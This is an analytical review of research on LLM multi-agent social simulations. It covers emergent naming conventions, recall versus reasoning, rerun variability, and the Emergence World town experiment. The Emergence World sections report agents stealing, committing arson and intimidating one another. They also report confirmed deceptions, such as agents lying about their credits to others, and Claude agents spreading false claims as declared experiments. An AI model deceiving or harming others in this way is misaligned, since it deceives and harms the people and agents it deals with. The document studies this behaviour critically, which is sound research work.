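The share of committed agents needed to switch a population from one letter to the other ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B to 67% with Llama-2. Overturning the letter a model favoured took more committed agents than overturning the other one. Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%.

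The 2% figure corresponds to one agent in a population of 48. Those agents remembered only three interactions, whereas the other models were run in populations of 24 with a memory of five. These differences in settings could explain part of the gap between models.

### The data-leakage objection

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections to the claim that these conventions emerged spontaneously.

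Barrie and Törnberg first object to a deletion rule in the experiment's code, which they say makes later matches more likely whatever the model does. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a similar rule in the classical naming game, where each simulated agent keeps a list of words. If the listener already knows the speaker's word, both agents delete every other word from their lists. Otherwise, the listener adds the new word.

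The published choices weaken this objection, because a successful match evidently didn't stop agents from adopting another letter. When a Llama-3.1-70B agent matched on Q and then met a partner that played M, it switched to M 93.6% of the time.

The other objection is that the models had already learned how such games work. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked each one, ten times, whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would converge. Most models identified the setup as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but they were worse at predicting how the game would converge.

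This objection applies even if a model hasn't memorised the naming game. A model that knows about coordination games may repeat choices that succeeded and copy its partner after failures, and a population of such agents can converge. Agents that worked out the same strategy from the payoffs would leave exactly the same record, so we can't tell from convergence whether the strategy was recalled or worked out. Barrie and Törnberg add that unusual symbols are unlikely to hide the game's structure. They would prefer a completely new game, but it would also have to represent some human behaviour worth studying.

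Prior training can also affect how people coordinate. Economics students, for example, are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games, but we wouldn't usually conclude that a convention among them isn't real.

The three naming game researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. If agents believed this and stuck to their first successful word, different pairs would settle on different words and the population would not reach agreement. The reply also cites the success of committed minorities and the spontaneous switching in Llama-3.1 populations, neither of which should happen if agents are following a plan to keep an established word.

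Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model uses that knowledge when it plays. They concede that this is difficult to test conclusively.

The reply is a convincing argument that the agents did not recall the outcome, but they could still have recalled a rule that produces it. For example, agents that repeat successes and copy partners after failures would also give in to a large enough minority. The table compares what we should expect under each explanation.

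| Observation | Agents recall the winning word | Agents recall a general rule | Agents work out what to do from the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models can name the type of game | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| The winning word varies between runs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Committed agents can flip the convention | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents avoid matching when it costs points | No | Only if the rule depends on points | Yes |

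Populations that mix different models provide another test, because their agents are less likely to share a favourite word. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that the stronger model's convention took over in such populations. This suggests that the other agents gave up words they would have favoured among themselves, which is hard to explain without influence between agents.

Even if the agents recalled a general rule, no instruction specified the winning word, so their agreement on it would still be collective behaviour. The possibility that they recalled the rule undermines the stronger claim that they discovered for themselves how to form a convention.

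### Taking the hints out of the prompt

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shall We Team Up*, made an early attempt to keep prompts from suggesting the answer by leaving out sentences such as "you may cooperate" and terms such as "price war". Their definition of spontaneous cooperation also excluded cooperation based on prior knowledge or trained values. Most of their agents ran on a single early version of GPT-4.

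In one game, 24 agents each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the agent closest to two thirds of the average won $1. Over 15 runs, the agents' choices became more similar with more rounds of discussion. When the prompt told agents to cooperate, they all chose the same number after one round. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents without this instruction learned to cooperate through conversation. But the game involved little competition, because tied winners received $1 each. The whole group could win by agreeing on a number, and no agent could earn more by breaking the agreement.

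In another game, two firms repeatedly set prices, with five runs per setting. The competitive price was 6, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 8. In the published example, firms that couldn't talk settled around 7 after 400 rounds, while firms that could talk approached 8.

Wu and colleagues argue that agents relying on prior knowledge would have tried to reach the best price from the start, whereas these agents took about 200 rounds. The delay is weak evidence against recall, because a firm that knows all about price-fixing still has to find the most profitable price and decide whether to trust its rival. The firms that could talk were already discussing price agreements in the first 30 rounds, so they had the idea early and carried it out gradually.

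The third scenario was an evacuation of 100 agents from a room with three exits. On average, 99.8 agents escaped within 50 rounds when they could not communicate and all 100 escaped when they could, so communication could add almost nothing to the number who escaped.

A model can recognise a famous game even when suggestive words are removed from the prompt. Before any discussion, the agents in the number game most often chose 33, with smaller peaks near 0, 22, 50 and 66. More than 61,000 people produced a similar pattern in a *New York Times* experiment in 2015. Wu and colleagues interpret the similarity as evidence of multi-step reasoning, since 33 is two thirds of 50 and 22 is two thirds of 33. But GPT-4's training data might have included descriptions of that experiment or others like it, and the phrase "two thirds of the average" is enough to identify the game.

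### How often models recognise the experiment

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) assesses how common such problems are by checking 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The percentages exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have distinct backgrounds, traits or roles | 85.4 |
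| Interaction | Agents respond to one another and not just to figures supplied by the experimenter | 92.6 |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5 |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7 |
| Unawareness | Most models cannot infer the purpose of the experiment | 37.7 |
| Realism | Researchers check the results against data on real people | 36.1 |

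Most of the studies (91.1%) violated at least one principle. The principles apply to claims about human society, so this result doesn't discredit the same share of research on agent populations. A study of what agents themselves do doesn't need human data. Minimal-Control and Unawareness are more relevant here because they concern whether behaviour came from the agents or from the experimenter's cues.

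To test awareness, the review gave each study's instructions to six models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models correctly identified the study's purpose in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 91% for public goods and common-pool games, the category that includes GovSim, but only 25% for open-ended societies. The 25% figure comes from at most ten studies, but the difference suggests that recall is a more plausible explanation for cooperation in a textbook game than for behaviour in a world like *TerraLingua*.

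An earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models found a recognition rate of 50.8%. The review attributes the increase to more capable models. This is plausible, but the studies also changed, so a better comparison would test both generations of models on the same instructions. The test also measures whether a model can identify an experiment when asked, which doesn't show that an agent does so during a game.

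Steering is harder to judge. The same six models flagged 50.6% of prompts as steering agents towards a result, but they agreed only moderately with human judges. They tended to count personality traits as steering even when people considered them a reasonable way to make agents differ. A stated goal such as maximising points can also be a legitimate condition of the experiment, but an instruction to display the behaviour under study reveals the expected result.

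### Five studies run again

The PIMMUR researchers also reran five published experiments under stricter designs. They chose studies that had released their code and violated Minimal-Control or Unawareness, so we can't infer from the results how often a typical finding would fail.

The clearest case is an experiment on fake news in which the original prompt told agents that people often show confirmation bias and that the agents should show "a similar tendency". Deleting that instruction reduced the share of agents who believed the news from 56% to 33%. In a chain of agents passing on a message, deleting an instruction to be as accurate as possible made the message drift further from the original. In both cases, the prompt had produced part of the reported result.

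Another experiment tested balance theory, the theory that friendships tend to avoid certain combinations, such as one person being friends with two people who are enemies of each other. The original prompt listed who liked whom and asked each agent to update its opinions. In the stricter version, agents had to infer these relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

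*The PIMMUR Principles* attributes this fall of 26 points to hiding the theory from the agents. But in its ablation, adding interaction made almost no difference, giving agents distinct profiles brought the reduction to 14 points, and hiding the theory brought it to 26. If these steps are cumulative, as they seem to be, hiding the theory accounts for about 12 points. The new task may also have been harder, since an agent can't balance relationships it has failed to infer. Some agents do seem to have understood the situation, because in the logs they remarked on the conflict between two friends and kept both friendships anyway.

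The stricter version of a study on following the majority replaced a list of other agents' answers with a discussion, and agents changed their answers less often. Agents may have recognised a classic conformity experiment in the list format, or a numerical majority may simply be more persuasive than a conversation.

One finding held up when the researchers removed a possible cue. In a study of how social networks grow, a few agents attracted far more connections than the rest, even when the researchers hid how many friends each agent had. The distributions of connections with friend counts shown and hidden were statistically indistinguishable. A result therefore does not always depend on a cue in the design, even when that cue could have produced it.

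### Changing the words

An experimenter can test for recall by replacing familiar words with invented ones. Ashery and colleagues tried nonsense strings and numbers in place of letters, and their populations still reached agreement. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) rewrites whole textbook experiments with invented content but the same structure. It tests individual agents, sometimes with scripted peers, so it doesn't show what happens in a freely interacting population.

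Agents given new words may still share a preference for one of them, or for the first item in a list. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, describes being misled by list order in a naming game with twelve small open-weight models, 24 agents and ten names. With six of the models, populations had formed a convention by the 50th interaction, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. Detailed records survived for five of these six models, and they show agents matching on the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 interactions. Agents choosing at random would match 10% of the time.

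Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents were recalling a convention rather than forming one, but the program had shown every agent the names in the same order. When each agent saw the names in its own order, five models still settled on the same name as before, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. The agents therefore shared a favourite name but needed some interaction to agree on it. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, only two of three populations agreed, and they took at least 14 times as long as with the shared order.

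The revised version also replaced unreadable replies with a random name, whereas the earlier version had counted them as votes for the first name. This change could account for some of the slowdown. Ashery and colleagues randomised the order of the names from the start, so a shared order can't explain their conventions.

### Changing the payoffs

A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the textbook behaviour loses points. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the textbook pattern is a rise in defection in the last round. Bin Tareaf made cooperation the better choice in every round, as in a harmony game. Qwen3-32B agents always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. They had nothing to gain by defecting, so this is good evidence of a remembered pattern.

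The ultimatum game allows a more precise test. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, a rejection leaves both with nothing, but people tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, a player that rejected an offer received 40 points. Offers of 33 and 37 distinguish the two explanations, because a player copying the human threshold would accept them, while a player choosing the higher payoff would reject them.

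Qwen3-32B accepted both offers, losing 7 and 3 points, but rejected offers of 30 or less. Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill set its threshold correctly. It was also the only model trained to reason. It rejected offers of 37 or less over 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. However, ignoring the payoffs isn't always a sign of recall. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40, which matches neither the human pattern nor the payoffs.

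Bin Tareaf also rewarded agents in the naming game for choosing different names. This did not reverse the finding that conventions form, which Bin Tareaf counts as a sign of robustness. If this means the agents kept matching, it is evidence against emergence, because agents that agree on a name even when they lose points for it are probably following a shared preference or a remembered script.

### Asking the agents

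The simplest test is to ask a model what the experiment is about, preferably in a separate session so that the question doesn't alert an agent in the middle of a run. Asking for details that the experimenter can check also helps. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) asked twelve models to describe two games and told them not to invent rules. All eight open-weight models reported no familiarity with either game. Gemini-2.5-Flash described one of them, Cleanup, in detail but gave the wrong length for a penalty, so it recalled the game but not the version used in the experiment.

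A model's ability to identify a game doesn't show that this knowledge affected its behaviour. In Bin Tareaf's study, recognising a game did not predict any of the behavioural results. An experimenter can test the effect directly by naming the game in the prompt for half of the runs, and Bin Tareaf's design includes such a condition. A change in behaviour would show that awareness can influence it, but the absence of a change would be ambiguous, because the agents may have recognised the game without being told.

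A more direct test would be to change the model's training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B and Ranke-4B, whose training data should not include experiments devised later. If populations of these models formed conventions, they could not be recalling the modern naming game, though they could still be drawing on the many descriptions of cooperation in old books. A failure to form conventions would be harder to interpret, because these models are small. The best comparison would be a model of the same size and design, trained on the same amount of modern text.

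## Why runs of the same society are hard to compare

A naming game takes minutes, so researchers can rerun it with new words or payoffs until they know what the outcome depends on. A society that lasts for weeks costs far more to rerun, and researchers often have only a few runs to compare. Emergence World, a simulated town from the company Emergence AI, is a useful example because its results are striking and documented in enough detail to check.

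*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the same town that ran in parallel for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents had the same names and roles in every copy. Kade, for example, was always the risk researcher and Lovely the community anchor. All the agents could use more than 120 tools and received live weather and news. Their energy ran down constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents could win in grants, receive as gifts or steal. Agents could also propose laws, which passed if 70% of agents approved.

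Four worlds each ran on a single model. The mixed world had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles | Votes in favour of proposals | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 98% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 55–85% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 80% | 4 |
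| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | 15 | 63% | 12 |

Most of the crime totals come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a blog post announcing the results. The vote shares for the Grok and mixed worlds come from the technology site Gizmodo, which wrote that 80% of the Grok world's proposals passed and 37% of the mixed world's failed. Both figures are probably shares of individual votes, which is what Emergence AI measured. The news site DigiconAsia made the same mistake with the Claude world, reporting 98% of votes as 98% of proposals.

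Even one run per world can refute some general claims, though explaining why the worlds differed is much harder. Low crime was not sufficient for survival, since the GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes and all died within a week. It wasn't necessary either, since all ten Gemini agents survived despite 683 crimes. A constitution, a town hall and instructions to take part in politics were not sufficient for self-government, since the GPT-5-mini agents never voted.

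### How far identical runs can drift apart

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times but published one "representative" run of each. They report that the numbers varied between runs, while the overall character of each world stayed the same. If so, the gap between no crimes with Claude and 683 with Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are harder to judge because the company released logs only for the representative runs.

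Chance can have large effects in a society because agents react to one another. On the first day in the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor, who punched back within a minute. Just over an hour later, Flora stole Anchor's credits. Akkil told the magazine Shaastra that kindness spreads too, and that an agent who gets a hug tends to hug others in the next hour.

Suppose each crime provokes r further crimes on average. If r is below 1, one unprovoked crime leads to a total of

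1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

crimes. That is 5 crimes if r is 0.8 and 20 if r is 0.95, so a small difference in how readily two models retaliate can produce a fourfold difference in crime. Luck also matters more when r is high. At 0.95, each stray punch adds about 20 crimes to the total, so two runs of the same model can end far apart.

*MANGO Arena* (2026) measured this kind of divergence in a simulated supply chain, where agents place orders and small swings in demand can grow as they pass from company to company. The researchers reran two models with identical prompts, settings and seeds (the numbers that fix the simulation's random events). With one of the models, Luna, a factory's demand amplification score was 6.9 in the first run and 113.4 in the second. No model call failed in either run, so the difference came from randomness in the model's output.

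The rerun also changed the conclusion about whether a fire in the supply chain affects the factory's average score. In the first round, the score was 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it, although some of the games without the fire had included failed calls. In the second, the fire appeared to raise the score from 17.1 to 99.4. An experimenter who ran only one round would have reported either a large effect or none. Some findings held in both rounds, such as both models amplifying demand at every stage of the chain.

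Random events in the environment can compound too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market of AI companies in 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One company, Orion Labs, finished with between 7% and 81% of the market. In the five runs where it had a critical safety incident in round 7, before it had grown large, it finished with between 7% and 44%. In the seven runs where it had no critical incident, it finished with between 39% and 74%.

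These 50 runs contain less information than they seem to, because runs with the same seed had the same early incidents, so there were only ten incident histories. All five runs with the round-7 incident shared one history, so something in that history other than the incident could have held the company back.

Chance differences between agents can also look like personality. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) gave each of 22 simulated cars a language-model driver. Within a run, some drivers tended to accelerate and others to brake, as if by personal style. But none of the 22 kept the same tendency across five runs, so the apparent styles were probably noise. If each driver's tendency were a coin flip in every run, we would expect only one or two drivers to keep the same tendency in all five, and there would be about a one-in-four chance that none did.

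The same could be true of Emergence World's most notorious agents. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the agents committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Time can't be the whole explanation, since the Grok agents were fighting within hours. Each world was run only once, so we don't know whether Flora, who burned down much of the mixed world, would do so again.

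### Worlds that end early

Crime totals are hard to compare between runs of different lengths, because a world stops accumulating crimes once all its agents have died. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes the Gemini world as having the most crimes, with 683 against 183 in the Grok world. But the Gemini world lasted 15 days and the Grok world about four, so both had about 46 crimes a day. The Grok rate also depends on how we measure that world's lifespan, because its logged violations continue into a sixth calendar day, and dividing by six gives about 30 crimes a day.

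The GPT-5-mini world's low total of two crimes may reflect inactivity more than restraint. Akkil and colleagues report that 0.4% of its actions were violations. If those violations were the two crimes, the ten agents took only about 500 actions between them before they died. Two Claude agents in the mixed world took 8,168.

Deaths also affect how we should interpret trends. Crime in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues interpret as either saturation or growing restraint. According to Emergence AI's own post, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Having fewer offenders and victims could explain the plateau even if no survivor became more restrained.

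Other measures leave out the dead altogether. The researchers calculated wealth inequality only for worlds with survivors, and only among those survivors, using the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and its maximum for n agents, when one of them owns everything, is

(n − 1)/n

This maximum is 0.9 for ten agents and 0.67 for three. The mixed world's score of 0.59 is 89% of the maximum for its three survivors, while the Claude world's 0.48 is 53% of the maximum for ten. The small gap between the raw scores therefore understates the difference between the worlds. The mixed world's three survivors were close to having one agent own everything.

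### Did Claude agents turn to crime?

The claim that attracted the most attention was Emergence AI's suggestion that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Its post describes Claude agents as peaceful in isolation but adopting "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed world. Euronews (2026) repeated that Claude agents contributed to the crime there. Security Boulevard (2026) compared Claude to a well-behaved teenager who goes rogue after falling into bad company.

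The paper reports 237 violations in the mixed world, of which the two Claude agents committed 3 in 8,168 actions.

| Model | Agents in mixed world | Violations in mixed world | Rate in mixed world (% of actions) | Rate in own world (% of actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 3 | 0.04 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 10 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 219 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

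Kade committed all three Claude violations in a single episode on day 10. After Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from Flora twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived through the same arson and committed no violations.

A Claude agent committed crimes in the mixed world, while none did in the all-Claude world. This looks more like retaliation than a change in norms. Claude agents may be just as ready to retaliate in the all-Claude world, but nobody burned down their homes there. Adding one scripted arsonist to an otherwise all-Claude world would help distinguish these explanations.

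Kade also had more opportunities in the mixed world, where it took 4,122 actions, than in the Claude world, where it took 1,826. At a rate of one such episode per 4,122 actions, Kade would get through 1,826 actions without one about 64% of the time, so its record alone is very weak evidence of a change. Luck is a less likely explanation for the whole group, because the nine other Claude agents in the Claude world also committed no crimes.

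The other rates also depend on a few individuals. Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations. Flora's rate was 7.8% and Mira's was 3.1%, while Anchor, the third Gemini agent, had a rate of 0.6%. Without Flora, the Gemini rate in the mixed world would fall from 4.2% to about 2.8%. Flora and Mira may not be independent examples, because according to Security Boulevard, a pair of Gemini agents with these names declared themselves romantic partners and burned buildings together.

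The Grok agents changed the most. Their rate was about a tenth of that in their own world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority held them back, but elsewhere they praise the Claude agents in the same world for continuing their research among a "high-violation majority". If the same neighbours can be called a good or a bad influence depending on the result, the explanation doesn't predict much. The Grok agents may have had fewer hot-tempered partners to fight with. One of them, Blackbox, committed nine of their ten violations, and the other two committed one between them.

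Akkil and colleagues also argue that violation rates depend on the model, not the role. Kade's violation rate was 3.6% in the Grok world and 0.07% in the mixed world, where Kade ran on Claude. Comparing the same character is a good idea, but Kade's neighbours changed along with the model.

Press accounts sometimes mix up events from different worlds, because every world had agents named Flora and Mira. Security Boulevard goes straight from the Gemini world's total of 683 crimes to Mira voting for its own deletion. All ten agents in the Gemini world survived, so Mira's deletion must have happened in the mixed world.

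### Counting crimes and lies

The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237 violations. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The project's GitHub page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, includes intimidation in its measure of public order, whereas the paper counts only punches, thefts and arson, and excludes failed attempts.

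That explanation doesn't quite work. The 237 violations include Kade's threat, which was an act of intimidation, so the breakdown doesn't strictly follow its own definition. The arson counts are also inconsistent, since the breakdown gives Flora 28 arsons and the paper's account of Flora's campaign mentions 56, exactly twice as many. Some counts may include failed attempts or log entries that appear twice. Until someone recounts the logs one tool at a time, it seems best to use 237 only for comparing agents within the mixed world, and to treat 352 as a total under a broader definition.

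Deception is harder to count because agents can lie without using any special tool. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible violations, then checked its deception flags against the world's records, including a ledger of every credit transfer.

| World | Flagged as deception | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
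| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In most of the confirmed cases, an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down, when the ledger showed that it had some. In the "declared experiments", Claude agents had agreed to spread false claims to test how others would respond.

False alarms were unevenly spread because the judge sometimes flagged truthful reports of theft or arson as fabrications, and it had more chances to do so in worlds with more crime. Checking against the ledger removed these errors, but the Claude world's lead remains uncertain. Its agents lied about credits, which can be checked in the ledger, while half of the flags in the Gemini world concerned claims that no record could confirm or refute, so that world may have had more lies than could be verified.

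The judge also counted actions separately, so one lie told to five agents produced five flags. All 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The Claude world also lasted longer than the Grok world, and the rates of confirmed deception were similar, at 1.2 per day in the Claude world and about 1 per day in the Grok world. There is still good evidence that the Claude agents deceived one another, which their clean criminal record would not have shown.

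The Claude world's 98% approval may overstate how much its agents agreed. In a world of ten agents, a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had voted for it. If voting closed at that point, up to three opponents might never have recorded a vote. The Claude world averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, close to the six needed to pass.

### More than the model differed

Akkil and colleagues describe the underlying model as the only variable in their experiment. But each agent's prompt included the name of the model it ran on, so the prompts differed between worlds too. An agent told it runs on Grok might act out what it has read about Grok. Replacing the model's name with a neutral label would remove this possibility.

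The models in every world also ran with their developers' default settings for temperature and context window (how much text a model can take in at once). The agents may therefore have differed in how randomly they chose and how much of their past they could see. Changing only the memory window turned cooperation into defection in some of the repeated games. The Grok model was a non-reasoning version, and written reasoning also had large effects in those games.

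The agents may also have differed in how quickly they acted. Energy ran down constantly, so an agent that acted less often had fewer chances to earn credits and recharge before it starved. This might partly explain the deaths in the GPT-5-mini world, though the agents may also have failed to understand what they needed to do.

The paper describes the four models as matched by cost and warns that each company's flagship might behave differently. Even the match is questionable, because Flash and mini are names for small, cheap models, whereas Sonnet is larger than Anthropic's Haiku line. The Claude world may have done well partly because it had the most capable model.

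Every world had the same tools, so the tools can't explain the differences on their own, but they affect what the crime totals mean. The program gave agents ready-made tools for punching, stealing and arson. It warned that these were crimes, but the prompt also presented punching and intimidation as ways to restore an agent's influence. The arson tool's description reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", and Blackbox's role description told it to "take what you can". The totals therefore measure how readily each model committed crimes that the experimenters had suggested, not whether it would have produced them without the suggestion.

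### Confounds and their remedies

The same problems can affect any long simulation.

| Confound | How it distorts the comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Early chance events | One attack or alliance changes everything that follows | Start several worlds per setting, and restart some from a saved point to see which events mattered |
| Sampling randomness | The same prompt leads to different choices | Rerun an unchanged setting and compare any effect with the spread |
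| Silent model updates | A model changes while its name stays the same | Use a dated version or open weights, and run the settings side by side |
| Unequal speed or number of calls | Some agents get more chances to earn, help or steal | Give every agent the same number of turns, and record failed calls |
| Differing context lengths | Some agents see more of their past | Set the same limit for every model |
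| Survivorship | Dead agents and extinct worlds drop out of the averages | Report outcomes for all starting agents, and rates per agent per day |
| Measures chosen after the result | Researchers can pick the measure that makes a difference look large | Fix the measures and thresholds before the main runs |

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) applied several of these remedies to the same ten characters. Every living agent took one turn per simulated hour, and the researchers carried out 79 main runs, with three to five per condition. They defined collapse as fewer than five of the ten agents being alive at the end. They chose Grok because the Grok world had done worst in Emergence World. That result may have been partly bad luck, so new Grok runs might do better even without guardrails. The study therefore needs its own control runs as a baseline instead of the original world.

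It also used a different Grok version, grok-4.20-0309-non-reasoning, whose name appears to include a date. Emergence World's models had names such as gpt-5-mini and gemini-3-flash-preview, which a developer could reuse for an updated model. There is no sign that this happened during the 15 days, but anyone repeating the experiment next year could get a different model under the same name, or find that the model is no longer available. They would also get different news and weather unless they turned off the live feeds.

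Emergence World also shows how measures can change after the results are in. The GitHub page, which predates the paper, lists nine indicators, and the paper has eleven. One of the new indicators revealed the deception in the Claude world, which made the best-behaved society look worse, so adding indicators isn't necessarily self-serving. But the more indicators researchers try, the more likely it is that some will show a large gap by chance.

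The researchers' labels for the worlds are a bigger problem. Their rubric defines "collapse" as fewer than half of the agents still operating before the end. By that definition, the GPT-5-mini world, with no survivors, and the mixed world, with three, both collapsed. But the researchers labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", a label that under the rubric is only for worlds with an intact population, and they labelled the mixed world "complexity". They then observed that the five worlds fell into distinct clusters, which is less surprising because they assigned the labels themselves after seeing the runs.

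A simple method can measure how much worlds vary. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents recommended songs in eight parallel worlds at each level of social influence. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in market share across all 28 pairs of worlds. If a song gets 10% of recommendations in four worlds and 2% in the other four, then 16 of the 28 pairs differ by 8 points, and the average difference is about 4.6 points.

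*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) looks for where small differences grow by making the same small change to a prompt in two games, one between a model and a fixed opponent and one between two models. If the change has more effect in the game between two models, their reactions to each other must be amplifying it.

*ODD+LLM* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, asks researchers to state how many runs they did and whether their reported variation is between runs, agents or something else. It distinguishes papers that report a single run from those that never give a number. To demonstrate the standard, the paper reruns the naming game with the letters Q and M, using 20 populations per setting. Single agents had leaned towards M, but only 7 of the 20 baseline populations settled on it. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time, so even 20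 runs were too few to tell which letter the populations favoured.

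## Designing experiments that isolate a cause

The five towns in Emergence World differed in so many ways that comparing them afterwards could not settle why they turned out as they did. A planned ablation can avoid that problem. Suppose the claim is that agents on a certain model need the prompt lines about earlier months for the woodlot to last a year. The test could go like this:

1. Fix the outcome and its threshold. A run passes if trees are still standing after month 12. Write this down, along with the number of runs, before the main runs start.
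2. Choose one component. Here it is the block of lines about earlier months. The baseline agents in *Project Sid* lacked several modules at once, so their failure couldn't show which one mattered.
3. Remove the block from every agent's prompt.
4. Put a matched replacement in its place, so that the prompt stays equally long and the program makes equally many model calls.
5. Assign runs to the two settings at random and alternate between them, so that an unannounced model update affects both.
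6. Repeat whole runs, starting from month 1 each time.
7. Restore the block and check that the woodlots survive again.

Whether an experiment finds a collective behaviour can depend on the threshold used to define it. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on regulating AI. They varied how strongly the network linked like-minded agents and ran each version 30 times. On average, agents on the same side accounted for 46.2% of weighted interactions in the network with the weakest such linking, and 54.2% and 53.8% in the other two. If an echo chamber is a network where more than 50% of weighted interactions are between agents on the same side, only those other two qualify. All three would qualify with a threshold of 45%, and none would with 55%. Ye and colleagues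 propose that researchers register in advance which design changes they will try and what result would preserve their claim.

Restoring the component catches mistakes in how it was removed. For example, deleting the memory lines might break the code that reads the agents' replies, in which case the woodlots would keep dying after the lines were restored. It's best to restore the component in new runs, or from a saved month with trees still standing, because memory can't revive a bare woodlot. Liu and colleagues did something similar in *The Memory Curse*. They replaced remembered defections with invented cooperation, then put the real rounds back step by step, which made cooperation fall again.

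### Choosing a replacement

The best replacement for the memory lines depends on the claim being tested. Weather reports of the same length would test whether the agents need any record of the woodlot. Lines from another run would have the right vocabulary, numbers and layout but describe different agents. If woodlots survived with those lines, the agents would need only an example of how such a year can go, not information about their own neighbours. If the experiment targets a module that makes its own model calls, the experimenter can leave the module running and give it observations from another run.

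The replacement should also match the format of the original. Ye and colleagues had pairs of gpt-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a persona that described them as strategic and keen to maximise their payoff. The persona was written as prose or as a bulleted list with the same meaning. The cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the layout of the remembered history had a much smaller effect on gpt-5.2, usually under 10 points. Matching the format may therefore need more care when replacing a persona or a goal than when replacing memory.

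Matching the number of model calls can also change the conclusion. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) studied groups of eight copies of Qwen3-122B. Each copy had a private brief about how to divide a budget, and some groups discussed the budget in pairs for 30 rounds. Every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, at the start and again at the end. The table shows how far the answers drifted, summed across five traits.

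| Setting | Community grants budget | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Brief and private writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief and conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

The top and bottom rows differ by about 0.9 points of drift. Agents that wrote only to themselves, with the same intended number of model calls, showed about three quarters of that difference, so Zheng and colleagues would probably have overstated the effect of conversation if they had compared only those two rows. The rest (0.23 and 0.20 points) may be an effect of talking to others, but it was too small to distinguish from chance with eight conversation runs and five private ones.

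### Why the run is the unit

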